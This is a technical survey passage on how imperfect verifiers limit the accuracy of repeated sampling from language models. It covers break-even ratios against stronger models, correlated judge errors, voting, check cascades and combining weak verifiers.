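In Iyengar's CodeContests simulations, stopping at the first accepted answer left 5% of the budget unused at the smallest budget and 25% at the largest. Using the rest on problems that still had no accepted answer, and choosing the generator again at each step, raised accuracy by an average of 0.56 percentage points over a fixed plan. The resulting accuracy roughly matched that of the fixed plan that turned out best. The gain was small because none of the generators could solve most of the problems. The method also doesn't account for the risk that accepting a wrong answer ends work on a problem.

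*More Bang for the Buck* recommends a simple way to share a budget of attempts among problems, which is to work in rounds, with one attempt per round at each problem that has no accepted answer yet. Its experiments compare this with staying on each problem until the verifier accepts an answer. On HumanEval, with Llama 3.1 8B and a simulated verifier that accepted 5% of wrong answers and rejected 5% of correct ones, a budget averaging one attempt per problem solved 60.6% of problems in rounds and 21.9% when staying on each problem. With an average of five attempts per problem, both methods solved about 84%, because the order of attempts doesn't change the accuracy limit.

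*More Bang for the Buck* proves that, for a large supply of problems of varying difficulty, this approach yields the largest number of correct accepted answers per attempt whenever t is greater than f. The proof doesn't include a cost for wrong answers. If there is one, the user should also stop before the first round in which an attempt's precision would fall below c/(1 + c), even if some budget remains. In the two-type model with c = 1, the user should use saved samples for second attempts but not for third ones.

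## Comparing the limit with a stronger model's single attempt

The budget for many samples from a weak model might also cover one attempt by a stronger model, which the user could submit without checking. Stroebl and colleagues choose between the two by comparing the strong model's single-attempt accuracy, q, with the weak model's accuracy limit. If q is higher, no number of weak samples can match the strong model's single attempt, as long as the verifier stays the same.

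### The break-even likelihood ratio

On a single problem, the weak model's limiting odds are p/(1 − p) × t/f. Setting these equal to the strong model's odds, q/(1 − q), gives the likelihood ratio at which the two options are equally accurate. Writing odds(x) for x/(1 − x),

break-even t/f = odds(q) / odds(p)

For example, if the weak model solves a problem 30% of the time and the strong model 90% of the time, their odds of success are 3/7 and 9, so the break-even ratio is 21. A verifier that accepts every correct answer must then accept less than 1/21 of the wrong ones, or about 4.8%. If it accepts only 70% of correct answers, it must accept less than about 3.3% of wrong ones.

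| Weak model's solve rate | Break-even t/f, q = 70% | q = 90% | q = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.3 | 9 | 99 |
| 30% | 5.4 | 21 | 231 |
| 10% | 21 | 81 | 891 |
| 1% | 231 | 891 | 9,801 |

The weak model also needs more samples when its verifier only just exceeds the break-even ratio. With p = 30%, q = 90% and t = 100%, it needs seven samples to match the stronger model if f is zero, 11 if f is 4% and 17 if f is 4.7%. At f = 5% it never matches the stronger model, because its limit is 89.6%.

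Current models rarely write verifiers this good. In the main results of *VerifierBench*, checking programs written by 19 models accepted between 21% and 70% of correct solutions and rejected between 79% and 96% of wrong ones. Even a verifier that combined the best of both rates would have a likelihood ratio of only about 19. (As noted earlier, the benchmark's figures can overstate f, so the true ratios may be somewhat higher.)

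### Comparing averages over a set of problems

For a set of problems, the test compares the weak model's precision, averaged over the problems, with the strong model's average solve rate. Using average solve rates in the break-even formula instead can lead to choosing the wrong model.

In the earlier two-type model of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, the average solve rate is 55.9% and the verifier's likelihood ratio is 4. The model's true limit is 71.6%, about 8 points below a strong model with 80% accuracy. Using only the average solve rate, we would wrongly expect the weak model to win, because the break-even ratio would be 3.2, which is below the verifier's 4. To reach 80%, the weak model would need a verifier with an f of about 12%, or a ratio of about 8.

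The strong model may also lead on only some of the problems. Suppose it solves the easy ones 94% of the time and the hard ones 61% of the time, which averages to about 80%. With unlimited samples, the weak model would be slightly more accurate on the easy problems (96%) and much less accurate on the hard ones (37%). A user who could tell easy problems from hard ones would need the strong model only for the hard ones.

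### GPT-4o against weaker models

Stroebl and colleagues ran this comparison on two sets of short Python problems. They used the original unit tests as the verifier and the extended EvalPlus tests to judge whether a solution was actually correct. The strong model was GPT-4o. The weaker models included Llama 3.1, Phi-3, Cohere's Command models, Code Llama 7B and 13B, CodeGen, CodeGen2, CodeT5p 16B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, all from 2024 or earlier. For many of the older models, they reused samples released by Liu and colleagues.

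| | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per task | at least 200 (1,000 for Command Light) | 50 |
| Tasks before exclusions | 164 | 378 |
| Excluded because programs passed the extended tests but failed the original ones | 14 | 29 |
| Excluded because of faults in the extended tests | 0 | 28 |
| Tasks analysed | 150 | 321 |
| Tasks where the original tests had a precision below 90% | 70 (47%) | 128 (40%) |

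They plotted each model's estimated accuracy with unlimited sampling and drew a horizontal line at GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy. In many cases the weaker model was below the line, so no amount of sampling would bring it level with GPT-4o. Only the plots show which models these are. Weaker models tended to have lower estimated limits, and this relationship was stronger on the tasks with poor tests. Excluding the inconsistent tasks made no significant difference to the results.

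Some weak models never produced an accepted program for certain tasks, so the data give only the lower and upper bounds described earlier. A weak model can be ruled out only if its upper bound is below the strong model's single-attempt accuracy. If a weak model's limit is between 68% and 88%, a strong model with 90% accuracy is ahead wherever the limit falls in that range, but one with 80% may not be.

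Stroebl and colleagues treat any program that passes the extended tests as correct. They argue that the gaps would only be larger if some of those programs were wrong. This is plausible but not certain, because undetected bugs in GPT-4o's programs would also lower q. They also didn't check whether some models had seen the original tests during training.

Accepted programs that were wrong also tended to be worse written. When the prompt asked for a particular naming style, a comment on every line, or short lines and functions, they followed the instruction less often than correct programs. This is another disadvantage of relying on a weak model, since more of its accepted programs are wrong.

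### Why stronger models' mistakes pass more often

As the first section explained, a weaker model's accepted answers can be wrong more often even though the verifier accepts a smaller share of its wrong answers. In Iyengar's analysis, the rank correlation between f and single-attempt accuracy is 0.97 across 17 models on HumanEval and 0.95 across ten models on MBPP.

By Bayes' rule, if t is 100% for both models, both trends hold when switching from the weak model to the strong one multiplies the odds of solving the problem by more than it multiplies f. Going from Vicuna-7B's f of 1.5% to GPT-4o's 31% multiplies f by about 21. If the weak model solves a problem 10% of the time, the strong model has to solve it more than 70% of the time for its accepted answers to be more reliable. If the strong model solves it only 50% of the time, 24% of its accepted answers are wrong, compared with 12% of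 the weak model's.

Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weak models understand the problems less well and so write fragile programs that pass only because the tests have gaps. A simpler explanation fits the figures for f. Most of a weak model's wrong programs fail even basic tests, but it writes so many that the few that pass make up a large share of what the verifier accepts. A strong model writes fewer wrong programs, but they are probably closer to correct, so basic tests miss a larger share of them.

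The pattern extends beyond unit tests. Zhou and colleagues found that language-model verifiers accept more of a strong generator's correct answers but catch fewer of its wrong ones.

When a verifier gives scores, the effect may depend on where the user sets the threshold for accepting an answer. Iyengar compared how 19 reward models scored MATH-500 answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 passed the larger model's wrong answers more often. Iyengar then set a separate threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed. With these thresholds, only nine of the 19 passed the larger model's wrong answers more often, about what chance would produce. The reward models had tended to score the larger model's answers higher, whether right or wrong. A fixed set of unit tests has no such threshold to adjust.

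For the break-even test, the user has to measure t and f on the weak model's own answers. Suppose the weak model has a solve rate of 30%, the verifier has t = 100%, and the strong model's accuracy is 90%. Using the f measured on GPT-4o's answers, 31%, would give a limit of 58%, well below the strong model. Using the f measured on Vicuna's, 1.5%, would give 97%, which is above it.

However, a low average f doesn't guarantee a high limit for a whole set of problems. At a solve rate of 1%, even an f of 1.5% gives a limit of only 40%, and weak models have many problems with solve rates that low. Some of those problems also have much worse tests than average.

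### Small and large models in 2026

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared newer models on tasks that an agent completes by typing commands into a terminal, such as configuring a server or repairing a code repository. The small models were Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained for terminal work. The large model was GLM-5.2, an open model with 744 billion parameters. Each model made 32 attempts at each of the 100 tasks in TBLite and the 89 harder tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1.

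A model scored each attempt between 0 and 1 by reading its log, without running anything. The system submitted the highest-scoring attempt, which counted as correct if it passed the benchmark's own tests.

| | TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, one attempt | 42.0% | 21.6% |
| Best of 32, checked by Qwen3.5-9B | 54.2% | 35.8% |
| Best of 32, checked by GLM-5.2 | 64.6% | 44.0% |
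| Coverage with 32 attempts | 85.0% | 56.2% |
| Tmax-9B, one attempt | 55.1% | 31.5% |
| Best of 32, checked by Tmax-9B | about 62% | about 45% |
| Best of 32, checked by GLM-5.2 | about 76% | about 47% |
| Coverage with 32 attempts | 84.0% | 61.8% |
| GLM-5.2, one attempt | 72.8% | 62.3% |

(The approximate figures follow from the share of the gap between one attempt and coverage that each verifier closed.)

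When the small models checked their own work, their accuracy with 32 attempts was still well below GLM-5.2's with one. On TBLite, the gap came from selection, because both small models' coverage was above GLM-5.2's single-attempt accuracy. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, even a perfect verifier choosing among 32 attempts would have left Qwen3.5-9B 6 points below GLM-5.2's single-attempt accuracy and Tmax-9B just below it.

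On one task, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in one of 32 attempts but judged 31 of them successful. The attempt it chose was correct only 3% of the time, no better than picking at random. When GLM-5.2 judged the same 32 attempts, it picked the correct one every time.

Tmax-9B seems to overtake GLM-5.2 on TBLite when GLM-5.2 does the checking, scoring about 76% against 72.8%. That lead is uncertain, because GLM-5.2 averaged 79.7% in a separate set of three trials with the same agent software. Using GLM-5.2 to check 32 long logs also takes a lot of computation, and GLM-5.2 itself reaches about 87% when it chooses among 32 of its own attempts.

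These results are for 32 attempts and don't establish the limits. On TBLite, most of the improvement came within about eight attempts, but on Terminal-Bench 2.1 accuracy was still rising at 32. Because the verifiers give scores, the limits depend on the highest-scoring attempts, which such a small sample can't determine.

A weak generator with a strong verifier can still be efficient if checking an answer takes less computation than writing one. Zhou and colleagues found that weak generators came close to larger ones when GPT-4o was the verifier. In one case study, a weak generator with a strong verifier matched a strong generator's accuracy while using fewer tokens.

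Small models may be closer to large ones as verifiers in mathematics than on terminal tasks. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compares models by balanced accuracy, the average of t and 1 − f. The scores range from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

But the smaller open models also accept flawed proofs considerably more often. Balanced accuracy can hide how much this matters because, like the main metric of *VerifierBench*, it depends on the difference between t and f rather than their ratio.

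A model may also be more likely to accept a wrong answer if it wrote that answer itself. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tests this on questions about medical images by having each verifier judge wrong answers from six models without knowing which model wrote them. Verifiers were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models, after adjustment for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each model's errors were. An f measured on other models' answers could therefore be too low for self-verification.

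### Gemini 1.5 Pro against o1-preview

Repeated sampling has nevertheless let one model outperform a stronger one. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) used Gemini 1.5 Pro both to write answers and to check them, and compared the result with a single attempt by o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering.

For each question, Gemini wrote 200 answers. To check an answer, it rewrote the solution as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs, searched for errors and judged the answer right or wrong. Each answer's score was the average of up to 50 of these judgments. If the top three answers had scores within 5 percentage points of each other and disagreed on the result, Gemini compared each pair 100 times, and the system submitted the answer that won the most comparisons.

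| Questions answered correctly | Gemini, one attempt | Gemini, majority vote of 200 | Gemini, 200 checked answers | o1-preview, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, Exam II (15) | 1 | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 467 | 428 |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 104 | 118 | 135 | 131 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 97 | 95 |

The checked answers beat o1-preview on all four sets, but on three of them by only one to four questions, and each score comes from a single run. On MATH, where the lead was large, a majority vote with no verifier also beat o1-preview. These comparisons use published scores for o1-preview. When Zhao and colleagues ran the model themselves, it scored 77% on LiveBench Reasoning instead of 67%, above Gemini's 69%, and 26% on AIME instead of 44%.

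The full process would cost an estimated $650 per AIME-style question. Dropping unpromising answers after ten checks would reduce this to about $200, and using the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash for the checks would reduce it to $12.

Flash also improved when it both generated and checked the answers. With 200 answers per question, it got more questions right than a single attempt by Gemini 1.5 Pro on three of the four sets and tied on LiveBench Math. Flash costs nearly 20 times less to run than Pro, but generating 200 answers and checking each one up to 50 times would cost more than a single Pro attempt.

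The result doesn't contradict the bound, which applies only if the strong model's accuracy is above the weak model's limit, and here it wasn't. On MATH the two models were almost equally accurate with one attempt, so the break-even ratio calculated from their averages is about 1, compared with about 12 on AIME.

Zhao and colleagues measured their verifier's error rates on separate questions, using a threshold at which the two kinds of error were about equally common. They use "false positive" for a correct answer that the verifier marks wrong, so their labels have to be swapped to get t and f. On 54 hard MATH questions, Gemini accepted 86% of correct answers and 17% of wrong ones, a ratio of about 5. On six AIME questions from 2023, it accepted 93% of correct answers and 7% of wrong ones, a ratio of about 13.

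Both ratios are above break-even, though the AIME comparison is very rough because it relies on averages and few questions. Choosing the highest-scoring answer can also give a higher limit than accepting any answer that scores above a threshold.

Without the pairwise comparisons, Gemini scored 125 on LiveBench Math and 94 on LiveBench Reasoning, below o1-preview on both, and tied with it on AIME. The generator and the number of samples were the same as with the comparisons, so only the quality of the selection determined which model scored higher.

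### When a larger pool makes checking easier

Zhao and colleagues found that Gemini, used as the verifier, chose a correct answer more often as the pool of samples grew, although we might expect more choices to lead to more mistakes. They looked only at questions where at least one sample was correct and a majority vote did not already give the correct answer. Their explanation is that a larger pool is more likely to contain a correct answer that is also carefully argued, and so easier to recognise.

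One AIME question is the most extreme example. Of 200 answers, only one was correct and 124 gave the same wrong result, so a majority vote would have failed. The verifier still picked the correct answer, scoring it 98%. The most common wrong result scored 36%, and no wrong result scored above 76%.

The formulas for scored verifiers predict the same behaviour for some verifiers but not others. Dividing accuracy by coverage gives the probability of choosing correctly when at least one answer is correct. At a solve rate of 20%, this probability changes differently for the two verifiers from the earlier section on scores. For verifier B, whose highest scores go almost entirely to correct answers, it drops from 90% with two samples to about 85% with five, then climbs to 94% with 20 and above 99% with 100. For verifier A, it falls from 90% to 64% over the first 20 samples and then stays close to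 its limit of 67%. A larger pool therefore raises this probability only if correct answers make up a growing share of the highest scores.

*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves that sampling alone can't supply this ability. In its example, exactly one of several possible actions is bad, and the generator picks among all of them with equal probability. More samples make it nearly certain that the pool includes a good action. But the generator samples the same way whichever action is bad, so the information about which one to avoid has to come from the verifier.

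### When the strong model is too expensive

The break-even test assumes that the user has the budget for at least one attempt by the strong model. If not, weak samples can be the better choice even when their limit is below q.

In Iyengar's example on MATH, the smallest budget is equivalent to four samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and one sample from the 70B model uses about eight or nine times as much of the budget as one from the 8B model. A rule that always uses the strongest model therefore submits nothing. The same budget covers three 8B samples and their checks, which reach 36% accuracy, compared with 27% for a single 8B attempt. The verifier in this example is simulated, with t = 90% and an average f of 10%.

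At large budgets, always using the strongest model was close to the best choice. On CodeContests, with real unit tests as the verifier, using only the strongest model was best if every model cost the same per token or if the price rose with the square root of model size. If the price rose faster than that, using only the strongest model was about 0.9 points less accurate than the best choice.

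## Changing the verification to raise the limit

More samples can't raise the accuracy limit. The limiting odds of a correct answer are p/(1 − p) × t/f, so raising the limit requires increasing either the generator's solve rate, p, or the verifier's likelihood ratio, t/f. The obvious way to raise the ratio is to check each answer more than once.

### Independent checks multiply

Suppose an answer must pass two checks, with true positive rates t₁ and t₂ and false positive rates f₁ and f₂. Their errors are independent if, once we know whether an answer is correct, one verdict tells us nothing about the other. A correct answer then passes both checks with probability t₁t₂ and a wrong one with probability f₁f₂, so the likelihood ratios multiply:

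combined ratio = (t₁/f₁) × (t₂/f₂)

If a problem has a solve rate of 20% and each check has t = 90% and f = 5%, the ratio t/f is 18. One check gives odds of 1/4 × 18 = 4.5, which is a limit of 82%. Two checks give odds of 81 and a limit of 99%. Only 81% of correct answers pass both checks, so rejection sampling needs 6.1 attempts on average, compared with 4.5 for one check.

Aksu proves the general version. Writing odds(x) for x/(1 − x), the number of independent checks with ratio R needed to reach a limit L is

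k ≥ ln(odds(L)/odds(p)) / ln R

With R = 18, four checks would raise accuracy on a problem with a 1% solve rate to above 99%. Even with the language-model judges on MATH-500, whose pooled ratio is about 1.8, six independent verdicts would raise accuracy on a problem from 20% to 90%.

Real checks are rarely independent. Running the same unit tests again gives the same verdict, so the second run has a ratio of 1. Aksu also proves that when several checks rely on the same evidence, no combination of them can beat the best possible decision from that evidence. If a bug shows up only when the program runs, more judges who only read the code may not help.

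### The same wrong answers fool many checks

Some wrong answers are more convincing than others. To model this, give each answer its own probability q of passing a single check, and assume that verdicts on the same answer are independent given q. A wrong answer passes two checks with probability q². Averaged over the wrong answers, this is

false positive rate of two checks = f² + variance of q

If q is 5% for every wrong answer, its variance is zero and only 0.25% of wrong answers pass both checks. If instead 5% of wrong answers always pass and the rest never do, 5% pass both, and the second check catches no additional wrong answers. In general, the variance equals f(1 − f) times the correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong answer. With a correlation of 0.3, 1.7% of wrong answers pass both checks. The limit in the example is then 92% instead of 99%, if verdicts on correct answers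 are still independent.

Correlations of this size are common. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked judges to choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with reference labels. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent judges:

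effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

For the ten judges, the result is 3.5. This number measures how precisely a panel estimates an average, and Hossain and colleagues warn that it doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

More accurate judges shared more of their mistakes. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly 91–93% of the time on RewardBench, a collection of such response pairs. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Choosing judges from different companies didn't reduce this correlation. Among six frontier models, it averaged 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 between models from the same company.

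The errors of frontier models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small-model judges to the six frontier judges doubled the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but majority-vote accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three frontier models from different companies reached 93.3% on their own. A judge with independent errors must also be accurate enough to improve the majority vote.

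### When a majority vote lowers the limit

Instead of requiring every check to pass, a user can call a judge k times and accept an answer if most of the calls accept it. With k odd, an answer with acceptance probability q passes the vote with probability

B(q) = P(more than k/2 of k calls accept)

For three calls, this is 3q² − 2q³. As k grows, B(q) approaches 1 if q is above one half and 0 if it is below. Voting therefore makes the more likely verdict even more likely, including when that verdict is wrong.

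Let T_k be the average of B(q) over correct answers and F_k the average over wrong ones. These are the vote's true and false positive rates, so the limiting odds are p/(1 − p) × T_k/F_k. The solve rate is the same with one call or many. Voting therefore lowers the limit exactly when T_k/F_k is below T₁/F₁, which we can rearrange as

F_k/F₁ > T_k/T₁

Repeated verifier calls lower the accuracy limit only if false acceptances grow by a larger factor than true acceptances. Iyengar proves this and gives an example with a solve rate of 40%. Of the wrong answers, 60% are convincing and pass each call with probability 75%, while the other 40% pass with probability 5%. A single call therefore accepts 47% of wrong answers. With unlimited calls, all the convincing ones pass and the others fail, so the false positive rate rises to 60%.

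The effect on the limit depends on how often each correct answer passes. Suppose 90% of correct answers always pass and 10% never do. Voting doesn't change which of them pass, so t stays at 90% while f rises, and the limit falls from 0.36/(0.36 + 0.282) = 56.1% to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.36) = 50.0%. If instead every correct answer passes each call with probability 60%, unlimited voting raises t from 60% to 100%. In this case t grows by a larger factor than f, so the limit rises from 46.0% to 52.6%.

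| Calls per answer | Share of wrong answers that pass | Limit if correct answers always or never pass | Limit if each correct answer passes 60% of calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.0% | 56.1% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 50.9% | 54.1% | 45.9% |
| 9 | 57.1% | 51.3% | 46.1% |
| Unlimited | 60.0% | 50.0% | 52.6% |

In the last column, nine calls achieve almost nothing, because it takes many calls to turn a 60% majority into a reliable one.

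### Eight judges on two benchmarks

Iyengar tested the condition with the verdicts of eight language-model judges on answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each call went to a randomly chosen judge, so an answer's q was the share of the eight judges that accepted it.

| | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Change in wrong answers' acceptance, one call to nine | × 1.05 | × 0.75 |
| Change in correct answers' acceptance | × 1.03 | × 1.07 |
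| Problems on which nine calls changed the limit | lower on 61% | higher on 86% |
| Average limit, one call and nine calls | 71.7% and 71.8% | 56.9% and 63.8% |

On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and voting mostly confirmed those mistakes. Voting over nine calls lowered the limit on most problems, but larger gains on the rest kept the average almost unchanged. Measured accuracy changed by no more than 0.3 points at any number of samples. On GPQA, a majority of calls rejected enough of the wrong answers for voting to help, although forecasts from pooled error rates had overstated the gain.

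Extra judge calls also use computation that could generate more samples. When Iyengar counted a judge call the same as a generated answer in the compute budget, always making nine calls was 1.7 points less accurate than the best plan on MATH-500 and 3.8 points less accurate on GPQA. Always making one call was 0.1 points less accurate than the best plan on MATH-500 and 2.6 points less on GPQA. So with a fixed budget, making one call per answer was more accurate than making nine, even on GPQA, where voting raises the limit.

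To apply the condition, a user needs repeated verdicts on labelled answers. They should calculate the ratios separately for each problem where possible, because the pooled ratios on MATH-500 suggest a small loss that doesn't appear in the average limit.

### Requiring every check to pass

Unlike voting, requiring an answer to pass every check can't raise the false positive rate, because each added check can only reduce the number of wrong answers accepted. But each new check removes fewer wrong answers than the last. In *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, Han (2026) calculates how quickly the benefit fades, using the same per-answer acceptance probability q.

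A wrong answer passes k checks with probability q^k. Suppose for now that correct answers always pass. The limit is then

p / (p + (1 − p) × average of q^k)

With independent checks, the average is f^k, and each check removes the same fraction of the remaining wrong answers. When q varies, the wrong answers that survive the early checks are the most convincing, so later checks remove a smaller fraction.

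Han gives exact results for the case where q follows a beta distribution with parameters a and b. The share of wrong answers that pass all k checks is

a/(a + b) × (a + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (a + k − 1)/(a + b + k − 1)

For large k, this shrinks in proportion to k^(−b), much more slowly than f^k does. A small b means that many wrong answers pass almost every time. The table uses a solve rate of 50%, an average f of 30% and a correlation of 0.3 between verdicts on a wrong answer, which makes b about 1.6. In the last column, checks also sometimes reject correct answers. A correct answer passes a check 67% of the time on average, but this probability varies from answer to answer.

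| Checks that must all pass | False discovery rate, independent checks | Correlated checks | Correlated checks that also reject correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% | 31.0% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13.3% | 24.9% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 8.7% | 22.4% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% | 21.3% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% | 24.9% |

After ten checks, the formula that assumes independent checks understates the error by a factor of about 3,000. When checks are correlated, doubling their number eventually cuts the error only to about a third of its previous value.

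If some wrong answers pass every check, the error doesn't shrink to zero at all. When a share z of wrong answers always passes, the limit can be at most

p / (p + z(1 − p))

With z = 1%, the limit is 96% at a solve rate of 20% and 50% at a solve rate of 1%. Further checks that accept the same wrong answers can't raise it.

The last column shows that extra checks can also lower precision, which peaks at 79% with five checks, falls to 62% with 20 and tends to zero as more are added. In this example, correct answers that almost always pass are rarer than wrong ones that do, so a long series of checks removes correct answers faster. This decline can't be predicted from the first check, which has a good ratio of 2.2.

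False rejections slow down a system that keeps generating answers until one passes, and they also lower its limit unless f is zero, as explained earlier. The last column therefore applies to rejection sampling too, although Han suggests that false rejections only slow it down.

### How far to trust the cascade model

The model assumes that all checks on an answer have the same q and are otherwise independent. This suits repeated calls to one judge or to closely related judges, but not a mix of unit tests and a model that reads code, where the same answer can have a very different chance of passing each check.

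Han tested the estimation method only on simulated data. In one test, a model fitted to eight verdicts per answer predicted 95.4% precision after five checks, and the true value was 95.3%. The simulated acceptance probabilities came from a beta distribution, which is also what the method assumes. The test therefore shows that the method can recover the right curve when that assumption holds, but it doesn't show that the assumption holds for real judges.

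Users can measure the correlation with just two verdicts on each of many wrong answers, provided the generator in use wrote those answers. The share of wrong answers that passes every check is much harder to estimate. Han simulated one set in which 10% of wrong answers always passed and another in which the same 10% passed 97% of the time. With a solve rate of 50%, the accuracy limits are 91% and 100%, but Han could barely distinguish the two sets with five verdicts per answer and needed more, with fifty being enough.

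Unanimous judges can be wrong far more often than they would be if their errors were independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item on average. The models all gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% with independent errors.

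Other ways of combining the votes hardly helped. Even when given the correct labels, established methods closed at most 11% of the gap in accuracy between the panel and an independent panel. On two of three datasets, the best single judge beat the panel's majority vote by 2.5 and 6.5 points, and on the third they were almost level. However, a label counted as correct if it was the most common choice among 100 human annotators, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which the annotators disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.

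### Checks that fail in different ways

The correlation is likely to be lower when two checks use different evidence. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) tried this on SWE-Bench Verified, with 26 attempts per issue from a 32-billion-parameter coding agent. One verifier ran each patch against the project's existing tests and new tests that another agent had written. The other was a language model that read the agent's log and patch and estimated the probability of success.

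| Selection from 26 attempts | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| Running tests only | 43.7% |
| Reading the log and patch only | 42.8% |
| Both | 51.0% |
| Coverage | 64.4% |

Each verifier, used alone, levelled off in accuracy after a few attempts, but for a different reason. On most issues, fewer than 20% of the new tests distinguished the top-ranked correct and incorrect patches, and a few passed the incorrect patch while failing the correct one. The model that read the logs relied heavily on the agent's commentary. For one failed attempt, it gave the most attention to passages where the agent said its fix worked.

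The combined method kept the patches with the highest scores from the reading model, removed those that did worse on the existing tests, and ranked the rest by how many new tests they passed, using the reading model's score to break ties. The improvement therefore came partly from separating patches that the tests had scored equally, not only from the tests and the reading model correcting each other's errors. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) describes the same contrast between tests, which can be brittle or uninformative, and models that read code, which can respond to style instead of function.

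### Combining many weak verifiers

With many verifiers, the user also has to decide how much weight to give each one. If their errors are independent, the multiplication rule determines the weights. A verifier multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by t/f when it accepts and by (1 − t)/(1 − f) when it rejects. For example, a verifier with t = 90% and f = 10% multiplies the odds by 9 when it accepts, and one with t = 60% and f = 50% multiplies them by 0.8 when it rejects. Together, these two verdicts multiply the odds by 7.2, whereas a plain vote would be tied.

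*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) combines reward models and language-model judges into Weaver, the score that an earlier section compared with simple verdicts. With 33 of these verifiers and labels for every answer, the best weighted combination beat a plain average by up to 11.2 points.

Labels are usually scarce, so Weaver estimates the error rates mainly from how often verifiers agree. It converts scores to accept/reject votes, discards poor verifiers and uses the fact that, under independence, two verifiers i and j both accept with probability

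p tᵢtⱼ + (1 − p) fᵢfⱼ

Here p is the average solve rate, which Weaver estimates from labels on about 1% of the questions. Each pair of verifiers gives equations of this kind, which together determine the unknown rates. But verifiers that share mistakes also agree more often, so the method can overestimate their accuracy.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues report an average accuracy of 87.7% across their tasks, with Llama 3.3 70B as the generator. But in Iyengar's comparison, choosing the answer with the highest Weaver score worked well on MATH-500 and did worse than a single judge call on GPQA. The comparison doesn't show why, but one possibility is that enough verifiers accept some wrong GPQA answers for those answers to get the highest scores and be selected.

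### Stricter thresholds and finer scores

A stricter threshold can raise t/f, the ratio of the verifier's true positive rate to its false positive rate. If the ROC curve is concave, this ratio can't exceed the curve's slope at the origin, and raising it further requires a different way of scoring answers.

A judge asked for a rating usually returns only its most probable rating. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) obtained better scores from the same judge by averaging all the ratings it might give, weighted by their probabilities. The paper measured how often Gemini 2.5 Flash scored a successful attempt above a failed one on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and tried three changes.

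| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 20 rating levels instead of one | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| Average of 16 evaluations instead of one | 74.7% | 77.5% |
| Three separate criteria instead of any one | 75.2–76.4% | 78.3% |

The criteria were whether the attempt met every requirement, produced output in the right form, and had a log free of errors. Scoring each criterion separately can reveal a fault that an overall judgment misses. The benefit of repeating evaluations levels off because repetition can't remove a judge's consistent bias.

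Finer ratings work mainly by breaking ties. In one database task, a judge rating from 1 to 5 gave a correct and an incorrect attempt the same score in 88 of 100 trials and scored the correct one higher in the other 12. Breaking the ties at random would pick the correct attempt 56% of the time. Averaging over the same five ratings picked it in 69 trials, and averaging over 20 levels picked it in 77.

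Better ranking of pairs doesn't guarantee a higher limit, and neither does a larger area under the ROC curve. With all three changes and five GPT-5.5 attempts per task, accuracy on Terminal-Bench rose from 83.1% to 86.5%, while coverage was 92.1%. Kwok and colleagues didn't test enough attempts to show where accuracy would level off.

### Mixing generators

Adding a second generator changes the solve rate but leaves the verifier the same. Suppose two models each produce half of the samples, and the verifier has the same t and f on both. As the number of samples grows, accuracy on a problem approaches the precision at the average of the two solve rates.

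Mixing samples from two models can raise the limit a lot if the models fail on different problems. Suppose one model solves problem X 90% of the time and problem Y 1% of the time, while the other does the reverse. With a likelihood ratio of 18, each model alone has a limit of 99% on its stronger problem and 15% on its weaker one, for an average of 57%. An even mixture solves both problems 45.5% of the time and has a limit of 94% on each. If both models had the same strengths, mixing them would not raise the limit.

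Real models have much more similar strengths. Iyengar found that mixing Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on MATH produced a gain of 1.6 points. A forecast that assumed independent failures predicted 5 points, and one that included the correlation between their solve rates predicted 2.4. Mixing can also waste the budget on weak models. In simulations on MATH, dividing the budget evenly among all available models was about 17 points less accurate than the best plan.

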